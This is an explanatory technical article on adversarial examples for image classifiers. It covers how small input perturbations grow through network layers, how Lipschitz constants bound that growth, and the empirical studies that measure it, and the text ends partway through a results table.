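# How small feature differences between clean and adversarial inputs grow with depth, and how Lipschitz constraints limit that growth

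## Layers, adversarial inputs and Lipschitz constants

An adversarial input is an example, most often an image, with a small change chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. The change, called a perturbation, can be too faint for a person to see. The unchanged example is the clean input. A wrong label can have physical consequences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into lanes of opposing traffic, and stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs.

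A modern classifier passes its input through many layers, and a tiny difference between two inputs at the first layer can be large by the last. A layer's Lipschitz constant caps how much that layer can enlarge a difference. Lipschitz constants are one of the main tools for building classifiers that small perturbations provably cannot fool.

### From image to class

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel of a colour image, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A layer is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. In the simplest design, a layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed offset, and then applies an activation function to each number separately. The best-known activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutional layers, which are standard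 in image recognition, slide a small grid of weights across the image. This operation is also linear, so it can be written as a very large matrix of mostly zeros.

The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations, or features. Early layers of an image classifier tend to respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger patterns. The last layer returns one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. With K layers φ₁ to φ_K and an input x, the whole computation is a chain:

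scores = φ_K( … φ₂(φ₁(x)) … )

When a clean input and its perturbed version go through the same network, each layer produces two sets of activations, and the distance between them is the feature difference at that layer. The final class scores differ too, but the attack succeeds only if they change enough, and in the right direction, for another class to score higher than the one originally predicted.

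### Measuring a perturbation

Two norms are commonly used to measure how small a perturbation is. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the maximum norm to define the set of perturbations available to the attacker. Work on Lipschitz constants tends to use the Euclidean norm, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) considers only that norm.

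Perturbation sizes in the literature are given as multiples of 1/255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that digital images often use 8 bits per number, so they cannot record anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. A maximum-norm limit of 8/255 therefore lets every number in the image change by up to eight brightness levels. For the Euclidean norm, a usual limit is 36/255, or about 0.141. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) reports results at that distance and at two and three times it.

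A Euclidean limit of 36/255 and a per-number limit of 8/255 allow perturbations of very different sizes. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A Euclidean perturbation of 36/255 moves each number by about two thirds of one brightness level if it is spread evenly, or moves a single number by 36 levels if it is concentrated there. A perturbation that moves every number by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, which is some twelve times the 36/255 limit. A robustness figure therefore means little without the norm used to measure the perturbation.

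Neither norm models human sight well. A detailed photograph looks the same when shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift produces a large distance under both norms. Mądry and colleagues named better measures of perceptual similarity as a direction for future research, but a major advantage of the two simple norms is that researchers can prove results about them.

### Attacks and adversarial training

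Random noise of these sizes seldom changes a prediction, so attackers use the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when the scores favour a wrong class. Its gradient with respect to the image shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss.

A one-step gradient attack computes this gradient once and moves every number by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

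adversarial input = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

where ε is the maximum-norm limit. An iterated gradient attack takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient before each one, and pulls the result back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. Projected gradient descent, the standard version, usually finds worse perturbations than a single step does. That is no surprise, since the one-step attack aims at speed and makes no attempt to find the smallest effective change, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses. A network that withstands only the one-step attack has passed an easy test.

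Adversarial training is a defence in which an attack on the current network generates perturbed inputs at each stage of training, and the network learns to classify them correctly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce the error rate on one-step adversarial inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues formulated the method generally as a min–max problem of finding the weights that minimise the largest loss any permitted perturbation can cause.

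No practical attack is certain to find the worst perturbation, so adversarial training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training offers no guarantee, because the trained network can be tested only against the available attacks. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much any perturbation of a given size can change the network's output, including perturbations that nobody has tried.

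### The Lipschitz constant

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v, where the double bars stand for length in the chosen norm. The simplest case has one variable. With f(x) = 3x + 2, two inputs that are 0.1 apart always give outputs that are 0.3 apart, so L = 3. The offset of 2 plays no part, because it cancels in the subtraction.

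The Lipschitz constant of a smooth curve is its steepest slope. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects earlier literature that gave the sigmoid's constant as 1. A guarantee based on 1 still holds, because any number above the true constant is a valid upper bound, but it is weaker by a factor of four for every layer that uses a sigmoid. Many authors call any valid upper bound "a Lipschitz constant", but here the term means the smallest one.

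Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. The slope of f(x) = x² keeps growing as x grows, so no single L works for all inputs. We can still measure how far the function stretches distances near one particular point. For inputs within 0.1 of x = 1, the output differs from f(1) by at most 2.1 times the input difference. Within 0.1 of x = 10, the factor is 20.1. This factor is called the local Lipschitz constant. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) defines it relative to one nominal input and a set of permitted inputs around it. A local constant never exceeds the global one and is often far smaller. Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, is similar to x² in that it multiplies the input by itself and has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

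A classifier's scores vary continuously with the image, but the predicted class jumps, and a function with jumps cannot have a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that a "Lipschitz classifier" is therefore one whose function from image to scores has a known Lipschitz constant.

### What a matrix does to a distance

A matrix can stretch some directions more than others. For example, if two inputs to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) differ by (0.1, 0.1), the outputs differ by (0.3, 0.3), which is three times as much. If the inputs differ by (0.1, −0.1) instead, the outputs also differ by (0.1, −0.1). A difference of (0.1, 0) grows by a factor of about 2.24.

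This matrix stretches no vector by more than a factor of 3. Its singular values, the stretching factors along its principal directions, are 3 and 1. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which is the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer under Euclidean distance. It cannot be read off the individual weights, since no entry of this matrix exceeds 2 but the largest stretch is 3. A chosen perturbation does more damage than a random one of the same length because the attacker can aim it in the direction of greatest stretch, while random noise is spread over all directions.

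The nonlinear steps amplify differences less. ReLU preserves the distance between two positive numbers, maps two negative numbers to zero, and brings numbers of opposite sign closer together. It never expands a distance, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Some other activation functions can expand distances. Luo and colleagues put the constant of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, at about 1.13.

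Max-pooling shrinks an image by sliding a window over it and keeping only the largest number at each position. It never expands a distance either, provided that the windows do not overlap, a condition that Avant and Morgansen remark is sometimes overlooked in the literature. With 3×3 windows that advance two numbers at a time, a single number can belong to four windows. If it is the largest in all four, raising it by 0.1 raises four outputs by 0.1 each, which is a Euclidean change of 0.2. The Lipschitz constant of such a layer is 2. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) gives the same condition. The constant is 1 when the windows divide the input into separate parts, and otherwise depends on how many windows share a number. Under the maximum norm, overlap does not raise the constant above 1, because no output can change by more than the largest change among its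 inputs.

### The origin of the layer-by-layer account

The study of adversarial inputs to deep networks and the idea of explaining them layer by layer both go back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they used a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change.

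The search worked on every image they tried, in every network, from small classifiers of handwritten digits to AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, and a network with about a billion parameters. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, less than two brightness levels, and in the examples they printed the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise strong enough to make the handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly sixteen times weaker caused all of them to be misclassified. Battista Biggio and colleagues had independently reached a similar result in computer security by treating the evasion of a classifier as a minimisation problem. Their targets included neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

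To account for this fragility, Szegedy and colleagues proposed reading the network as a chain of operators, one per layer, each with its own Lipschitz constant. The product of these constants then limits how far the chain as a whole can stretch a difference. They computed an upper bound for each convolutional and fully connected layer of AlexNet, and every one came out above 1, so that expansion was possible from the very first layer. (They counted max-pooling as non-expansive without the condition on overlap.)

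A Lipschitz bound that is small enough relative to the top score's lead over its rivals rules out adversarial inputs. A large bound does not prove that they exist, because the difference arriving from one layer may not point in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. The growth of a small difference through the network, later called the "error amplification effect", is therefore only a plausible explanation of failure. Anyone building or assessing a defence needs to know where in a trained network the difference grows and what stops it.

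## How a small difference grows from layer to layer

Suppose that a clean input and its perturbed version reach a layer as activations u and v. The layer's offset cancels in the subtraction, its weights stretch u − v by at most their spectral norm, and the ReLU that follows cannot lengthen the result. Any other kind of layer obeys the same rule with its own Lipschitz constant. If δ_0 is the difference between the two inputs, δ_k the feature difference after layer k, and L_k the constant of that layer, then

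‖δ_k‖ ≤ L_k · ‖δ_(k−1)‖

The same inequality limits ‖δ_(k−1)‖ in terms of the layer before it, and so on back to the image. Substituting each inequality into the next gives Szegedy and colleagues' limit for a network of K layers, the product bound:

‖δ_K‖ ≤ L_K · … · L_2 · L_1 · ‖δ_0‖

When the layers' Lipschitz constants exceed 1, the upper bound on the difference's growth increases exponentially with depth. If every layer has a constant of 1.2, the difference can grow by at most a factor of 6.2 over ten layers and about 9,100 over fifty. If every layer is non-expansive, meaning its constant is at most 1, the difference cannot grow, however deep the network is.

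The bound also holds for the later part of a network on its own. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) applied it in *CARTL* to transfer learning, where a developer keeps the early layers of an existing network and retrains the rest for a new task. Even if the early layers give almost the same features for a clean input and an adversarial one, the retrained layers can enlarge the remaining difference. Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, uses the same bound to argue that a difference introduced early grows more than one introduced late, because it passes through more layers. That is true only if those layers expand differences, since layers with a Lipschitz constant of 0.9 shrink an early difference more than a late one.

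A layer's amplification ratio measures the actual growth at that layer: it is the feature difference after the layer divided by the difference before it. The Lipschitz constant is only an upper bound on this ratio. A spectral norm below 1 therefore guarantees that the difference shrinks, but a layer with a norm above 1 may or may not amplify it. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) blurs this distinction by treating a norm above 1 as a sign that the layer amplifies the incoming difference.

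### Ten layers in numbers

In a simple example, a network has two features and ten identical layers. Each layer multiplies feature 1 by 1.2 and feature 2 by 0.9, then applies a ReLU, which has no effect here because every value stays positive. The network predicts class A if feature 2 is larger after the last layer, and class B if feature 1 is larger. The clean input is (0.02, 1), and an attacker adds 0.05 to feature 1.

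| After layer | Clean activation | Perturbed activation | Feature difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.020, 1.000) | (0.070, 1.000) | 0.050 | 5% |
| 2 | (0.029, 0.810) | (0.101, 0.810) | 0.072 | 9% |
| 4 | (0.041, 0.656) | (0.145, 0.656) | 0.104 | 16% |
| 6 | (0.060, 0.531) | (0.209, 0.531) | 0.149 | 28% |
| 8 | (0.086, 0.430) | (0.301, 0.430) | 0.215 | 49% |
| 10 | (0.124, 0.349) | (0.433, 0.349) | 0.310 | 84% |

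The relative difference in the last column is the feature difference divided by the length of the clean activation. The clean input ends in class A and the perturbed one in class B, although the amplification ratio is only 1.2 at every layer. The order of the two features changes only at the last layer. After nine layers the perturbed activation is (0.361, 0.387), which would still give class A.

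If the attacker subtracts 0.05 from feature 2 instead, the network ends at (0.124, 0.331) and the class remains A. This perturbation has the same length as the successful one and passes through the same layers, but it shrinks to 0.017, while the product bound allows up to 0.31.

If we cap the factor 1.2 at 1.0 and keep the factor 0.9, the clean input ends at (0.02, 0.349) after ten layers, and the input with 0.05 added to feature 1 ends at (0.07, 0.349). The difference is still 0.05, and both inputs are in class A.

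### Why the product is only a ceiling

The ten layers reach the product bound because they all stretch the same feature. Suppose instead that one layer doubles feature 1 and halves feature 2, and the next halves feature 1 and doubles feature 2. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product bound is 4, yet the pair returns every positive input unchanged. The bound is exact only if the difference leaving each layer points in the direction the next layer stretches most. An attacker chooses only the difference at the input, which the earlier layers transform before it reaches the later ones.

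The attacker therefore cares about the input direction that the network as a whole stretches most. Near a given input, a matrix called the Jacobian describes how the output responds to very small changes. In a ReLU network, it is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with a matrix of ones and zeros between each consecutive pair to mark which neurons are active for that input. The Jacobian's largest singular value is the most that the network stretches any very small change near that input, and it can be far smaller than the product of the layers' spectral norms.

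Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) showed in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that a gradient attack searches for this direction. They compared the iterated attack with the power method, a standard way of finding a matrix's largest singular value. The power method takes an arbitrary direction, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along every singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the most stretched direction soon dominates. In the ten-layer network, the two overall factors are 6.19 and 0.349, so one round raises the ratio of feature 1 to feature 2 about 315-fold.

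An iterated gradient attack also runs forward through the network to get the scores and backward to get the gradient. Roth and colleagues proved that the attack is equivalent to the power method if the perturbation is too small to switch any ReLU on or off, the attack's loss is the distance between clean and perturbed scores, and the step size tends to infinity. Real attacks meet these conditions only roughly, but experiments support the result. In a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the directions the Jacobian stretches most, and progressively less with the others. The equivalence also explains why one-step attacks are weak, since a single round of the power method is seldom enough when many singular values are similar.

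Random noise is chosen without such a search. In the two-feature network, a random change of length 0.05 still leads to class B about a quarter of the time, when it points within about 43 degrees of feature 1. But in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any one chosen direction. Noise would therefore have to be about 55 times as long as a perfectly aimed perturbation to push equally hard along the most stretched direction.

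Training can widen the gap between the upper bound on growth and the actual growth. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, examined checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. As training went on, each layer stretched perturbations more, but the directions stretched by consecutive layers became less aligned. In two small models, the growth rate through the whole stack settled within the first 3% of training, while the rates of the individual layers kept rising. Measuring only the individual layers would therefore overstate how much more sensitive these models became.

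### Absolute and relative growth

If every weight in the ten-layer network is halved, each layer multiplies feature 1 by 0.6 and feature 2 by 0.45, so every layer shrinks every difference. The added 0.05 shrinks to about 0.0003 at the output. The class still changes from A to B, because the clean activation and the margin (the winning score's lead over the runner-up) have shrunk by the same factor. A small Lipschitz constant protects a prediction only if the margin does not shrink along with it.

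Doubling every weight is just as harmless to the prediction, but it makes the final difference 1,024 times larger. A large absolute difference deep in a network is therefore weak evidence of fragility unless we know how large the clean activations are.

Such rescaling doesn't affect the relative difference, so that measure is better for comparing layers, but it can grow even when the absolute difference doesn't. In the capped network, the absolute difference stays at 0.05 while the relative difference rises from 5% to 14%, because feature 2 shrinks from 1 to 0.349 and the clean activation gets shorter. A large relative difference also doesn't necessarily change the class. The input (0.04, 2) differs from (0.02, 1) by 100%, but the network puts both in class A because the proportion between the features is the same. Capping the expanding factor worked in this example because it brought 1.2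 closer to 0.9, which slowed the change in that proportion.

### Depth as time

A network resembles what physicists call a dynamical system, with the layer number in the role of time. The activations of one input, layer by layer, form a trajectory, and an adversarial input starts a second trajectory very close to the first. In a chaotic system such neighbours separate exponentially on average. The usual model is

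‖δ_K‖ ≈ ‖δ_0‖ · e^(λK)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the growth per step. A positive exponent means that nearby trajectories diverge and a negative one that they converge. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) uses the point where λ is zero as the boundary between ordered and chaotic networks. The ten-layer network has one exponent for each feature, ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 and ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, and only a perturbation along feature 1 diverges.

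Taking logarithms turns the product bound into a sum. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) applies this to a language model whose output returns as its next input. The largest Lyapunov exponent cannot exceed the long-run average of the logarithm of each step's greatest stretch. A positive average is therefore necessary for divergence but not sufficient, because a difference may not align with the direction that each step stretches most.

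Treating a network as a dynamical system is more informative when growth is measured at individual inputs rather than on average. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) computed the exponent for each input from the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian at that input. They first studied fully connected networks trained to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. In narrow, deep networks, the large positive exponents formed a ridge along the boundary between the classes, and at large depth the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge.

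A network with 16 hidden layers trained on handwritten digits showed a similar pattern, with exponents that were very small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters. When Storm and colleagues followed an attack that turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the boundary and fell again beyond it. Growth measured at a clean input can therefore understate the growth an attacker can reach by moving slightly away from it. The ridges of larger exponents faded as the layers became wider, so this pattern does not hold for every network.

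These authors also found that, at the ridge, total growth levelled off as they added layers. The network is trained to produce outputs that differ by about 1 for neighbouring examples of different classes. Once the layers together stretch the input difference that far, further depth need not add to the growth. Total growth in a trained network therefore depends on how close together the classes lie, as well as on the number of layers.

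The analogy has other limits. A pendulum obeys the same law at every moment, whereas each layer has its own weights and often its own number of features. The theorem that gives all starting points the same exponent concerns infinitely long trajectories, but language models have between 6 and about 100 layers, according to Farid. Exponential growth also has to stop where activations are bounded. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, illustrates this with a rule that doubles a number and keeps only the fractional part. If 0 and 1 are treated as the same point, the gap between starting values of 0.37 and 0.38 doubles at each step and reaches 0.32 after five steps, but it can never exceed 0.5.

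### Plain and residual networks

The networks so far are plain: each layer replaces the activations it receives. In a residual network, each block adds the output of a branch of ordinary layers to its own input, so that x becomes x + α·g(x), where g is the branch and α its scale. The path that carries x past the branch is the skip connection. If the branch has Lipschitz constant C, the difference after the block is at most the difference that took the skip connection plus α·C times as much from the branch:

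‖δ_k‖ ≤ (1 + α·C) · ‖δ_(k−1)‖

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) bounds the growth in ResNets, a widely used family of residual image classifiers, by multiplying such factors, with α = 1 and the product of two spectral norms in place of C. It concludes that this bound grows more slowly with depth than the bound for a plain network. The formula alone does not support this, because 1 + C is larger than C for the same weights. The conclusion holds only if residual branches have much smaller norms than plain layers. The factor also can't fall below 1, even when the block shrinks differences. For example, if the branch computes −0.5x, the block outputs 0.5x and halves every difference, but its factor is 1.5.

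Scaling down the branches as depth increases keeps the bound from growing indefinitely. With K blocks and α = 1/K, the bound is (1 + C/K)^K, which never exceeds e^C. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) derives this limit for the effect of a small weight change as it passes through the later blocks, and the same algebra applies to a change in the input. For C = 1 and 100 blocks, the bound is 2^100, about 10^30, with unscaled branches and about 2.7 with branches scaled by 1/100.

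A gentler scale of 1/√K controls typical growth but not the worst case. In a wide network with random weights, the branch's contribution is nearly at right angles to the difference on the skip connection. By Pythagoras, each block then multiplies the squared length of the difference by about 1 + α²C². With C = 1, 100 blocks and α = 1/10, the difference grows by a factor of about 1.6. If an attacker could find a direction in which all the contributions line up, the factor would be 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) proves that, with 1/√K scaling, the variance of the output's derivatives stays bounded at any depth in wide random networks whose input is a single number. This result concerns typical growth, and a single-number input leaves an attacker no choice of direction.

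In random residual networks, the difference between two inputs can also grow in absolute terms while shrinking relative to the activations. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, calculated the average distance between two inputs as they pass through very wide networks with random weights. With ReLU activations, the distance grows exponentially with depth, but the activations grow slightly faster and the two vectors become nearly parallel. Their formulas imply that the relative difference eventually falls in proportion to 1/depth. With tanh, an S-shaped activation function whose values stay between −1 and 1, the squared distance grows only in proportion to depth. The angle between the two vectors settles at a polynomial rate, which is slower than the exponential rate in tanh networks without residual connections. These results are for untrained networks without convolutions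 or normalisation.

Many modern residual networks normalise the input to each branch but let the running sum on the skip connections grow. *Transforming Rank* (2026) found that, at initialisation, activations in such a network typically reach a size of about 14.5 after 384 layers, compared with 1 if the network rescales the sum after every block. A difference of the same absolute size is therefore about fourteen times smaller relative to the activations when the sum is left to grow.

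For trained networks, Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, measured how sensitivity to noise changes with depth D. He expressed the result as a power law in which amplification is proportional to D^ρ:

| Trained network | Exponent ρ |
|---|---|
| Plain, fully connected | 0.55 |
| Residual, fully connected, fixed branch scale | 0.29 |
| Residual, fully connected, branch scale 1/√D | −0.06 |
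| Plain, convolutional | −0.03 |
| Residual, convolutional, unscaled branches | 0.09 |
| Standard vision transformer | −0.06 |

An exponent of 0.55 means that doubling the depth raises the sensitivity by about 46%. Skip connections alone do not stop the growth. Both fully connected residual networks have skip connections and are identical at eight layers, so the difference between the networks comes from the branch scale.

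These exponents describe how random errors accumulate with depth, not how a single adversarial difference grows. Tarawneh left the input clean and added independent random noise to every weight matrix and to the activations at every layer. The squares of independent errors add up, so the total relative error across D layers grows as the square root of D, an exponent of one half, even when no layer enlarges or shrinks the relative errors it receives. The plain fully connected networks therefore changed the size of random errors little, and most of the convolutional networks and transformers shrank them. An adversarial perturbation could still grow in any of these networks.

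Kent attacked the input itself and compared the size of the change in the output with the size of the perturbation. In untrained plain convolutional networks with 32 channels, this ratio rose roughly exponentially, from 0.75 at 2 layers to 109 at 32, then dipped slightly at 64. After training it was far higher but much less dependent on depth: 579 at 2 layers, 2,361 at 16 and 3,163 at 32, with another dip at 64. Trained ResNets with 18 and 152 layers had ratios of 781 and 847. (Kent's distances are averages per number, so the ratios would be much smaller in ordinary Euclidean terms, since an image has far more numbers than the 101 class scores.)

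The flat results for trained networks fit the levelling-off that Storm and colleagues observed. They also mean that the exponent per layer is a poor way to compare networks of different depth. The exponent is about 0.37 for the 18-layer ResNet and 0.044 for the 152-layer one, so the deeper network looks eight times as stable, even though the same small perturbation changes its output slightly more.

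## Measuring the growth in a trained network

Kent's ratios compare the change in a network's output with the change in its input, so they do not show at which layers the difference grew. Finding those layers requires recording the activations of a clean input and its adversarial version at every layer.

### The procedure

The quantities to compute at each layer are the relative difference and the amplification ratio.

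A sound measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose test images that the network classifies correctly, attack each one with an iterated gradient attack of a stated norm and size, and note which attacks succeed.
2. Run both versions of each image through the network and save the activations after every layer. In a residual network, save them after each block, once the branch has rejoined the skip connection.
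3. Compute both quantities for every pair of images, and keep the individual values as well as the averages.
4. Repeat the measurement with random noise of the same length as the attack's perturbation.
5. Repeat it with harmless changes, such as a slightly different crop or a mirror image.

Running the same clean image through the network twice is a useful check. If the two runs differ at any layer, some part of the network is still behaving randomly, as many networks do during training, and this will distort the results.

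The relative difference measures how far apart the two inputs are after a given layer, while the amplification ratio measures how much that layer contributed. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* conflates the two. Its "Layer Vulnerability Score" is the relative difference averaged over a batch of inputs, but the paper interprets a high score as meaning that the layer itself strongly amplifies perturbations. A score can also be high because of differences that built up in earlier layers. In the ten-layer example, the relative difference is 9% after layer 2 and 84% after layer 10, although the two layers are identical.

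The noise baseline matters because trained networks often suppress random noise. *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022) reproduces an experiment in which Gaussian noise was added to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a plain convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was 10% as long as the layer's input, and the relative error fell rapidly in the layers above. In such a network, even a perturbation that keeps the same relative size behaves differently from random noise. The language model BERT was much less resilient to noise, so each network needs its own baseline.

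### The denoiser experiment

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) used layer-by-layer measurements to find out why a defence had failed. They placed a denoiser, a network meant to remove the perturbation from an image, in front of the image classifier Inception v3. They used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained their first denoiser to make its output match the clean image pixel by pixel.

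Pixel error was a poor predictor of the classifier's accuracy. Against attacks with a maximum-norm limit of 16/255, the denoiser cut average pixel error by more than 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. A simpler denoiser left more than twice as much pixel error, 0.0360, but raised accuracy to 36.7%. At 4/255, the simpler denoiser left twice as much pixel error as the attack had introduced, yet raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%.

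Liao and colleagues then computed the relative difference at each layer for 30 randomly chosen adversarial images, using sums of absolute differences instead of Euclidean lengths. The attack took four gradient steps against three networks at once, including Inception v3, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. For comparison, they measured images with Gaussian noise. Denoising the attacked images made the difference at the input much smaller, but the remaining difference grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was far larger than the difference caused by random noise and close to that of attacked images that had not been denoised. They called this the error amplification effect. A likely reason is that the denoiser removed most of the perturbation's length but left enough in the directions that the classifier amplifies most.

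As a remedy, the denoiser was instead trained to minimise the difference between the class scores that the classifier, with its weights fixed, gives to the clean image and the denoised image. Training needed no labels and used 210,000 attacked images made from 30,000 photographs. Accuracy on attacked images at 16/255 rose to 69.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell by half a percentage point. The relative difference at the final layer fell almost to the level of random noise.

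At the pixel level, however, the new denoiser's output was further from the clean image than the attacked image was. The denoiser was adding a perturbation that counteracted the attack's effect on the upper layers. It also protected a ResNet that had not been used to guide its training, raising accuracy at 16/255 from 38.4% to 71.7%. A closely related version placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition for defences.

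The 69.2% came from attacks on the classifier alone. Liao and colleagues called these attacks white-box, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, but acknowledged in a footnote that the attacker did not know about the denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the denoiser and classifier as one network, using standard projected gradient descent. They needed no special technique because the denoiser is differentiable and contains no randomness. With a perturbation limit of only 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack could also make the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label to every image. Athalye and Carlini note that Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) had also found the denoiser ineffective in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*.

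The encouraging layer curve therefore held only for the perturbations used to measure it. A denoiser followed by a classifier is a deeper network, with its own set of input directions that it amplifies most, and the original attack had not searched for them. Measuring growth in a defended network requires an attack computed on the defence and classifier together.

Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a similar denoiser to match the features of a separate VGG-16 network at three layers. With the denoiser, the classifier reached 38.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 100-step attack that ignored the denoiser. Sivamani argued that the extra network would make an end-to-end attack very difficult. But the VGG-16 network is only used to compute the training loss, so an attacker can leave it out and compute gradients through the denoiser and the classifier.

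### Growth in a network with rounded activations

Developers often quantise activations, rounding them to a few bits, so that a network runs faster on cheap hardware. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that this rounding amplifies small perturbations, although rounding the colours of the input image does help against attacks. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255 was 39.3% at full precision, 30.2% with 5 bits and 19.0% with 4 bits. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.8% to 93.9%.

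To explain this, they took 128 test images, varied the attack limit from 1/255 to 8/255, and measured the relative difference after the first convolutional layer with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the difference when the attack was weak and enlarged it when the limit exceeded 3/255. A small change usually leaves an activation in the same rounding interval, so rounding removes it. A larger change pushes more activations into the next interval, and each of these then differs by a full interval width.

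Whether rounding helps at a given layer therefore depends on how large the difference is when it reaches that layer. Lin and colleagues plotted the relative difference at the input to each convolutional layer of VGG-16. It grew with depth, and it grew faster with fewer bits. They concluded that a perturbation small enough for rounding to erase in the image becomes too large to erase in the later layers. To limit this growth, they constrained the layers' Lipschitz constants during training.

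The VGG-16 curve is weaker evidence than the first-layer test. The text presents it as the distance between clean and attacked activations, but the caption describes a difference between full-precision and low-precision activations. A difference in precision would include rounding error that accumulates even without an attack.

### A few large jumps

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured growth on a larger scale and compared it with harmless changes. They used two ResNets and two VGG networks on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They divided each network into seven or eight consecutive steps and measured the mean squared change per feature before and after each step:

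d_k = ‖δ_k‖² / (number of features at point k)

A_k = d_(k+1) / (d_k + 0.0001)

A_k is a squared amplification ratio, adjusted for the number of features, with a small constant to avoid division by almost zero. For each step, they set a reference limit three standard deviations above the mean A_k under random crops, mirror images and random noise. They then ran four attacks: the one-step attack, projected gradient descent, the Carlini–Wagner attack (an optimisation method) and AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks).

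On average, 87.5% of attacked inputs exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly changed inputs. For attacked inputs, the largest A_k made up 70% of the sum over all steps; if all the values were equal, each would make up 12% to 14%.

| Dataset and networks | Attacked inputs above a limit | Share of the largest A_k | Most common place of the largest A_k |
|---|---|---|---|
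| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | 97.5%, 89.8% | 90%, 76% | Last hidden layer to class scores |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 and VGG-13 | 95.8%, 96.8% | 67%, 63% | Last hidden layer to class scores |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | 83.5%, 84.1% | 60%, 51% | Last residual stage |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 and VGG-13 | 82.3%, 83.9% | 80%, 78% | Last convolutional stage |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | 84.6%, 86.2% | 76%, 71% | Last residual stage |
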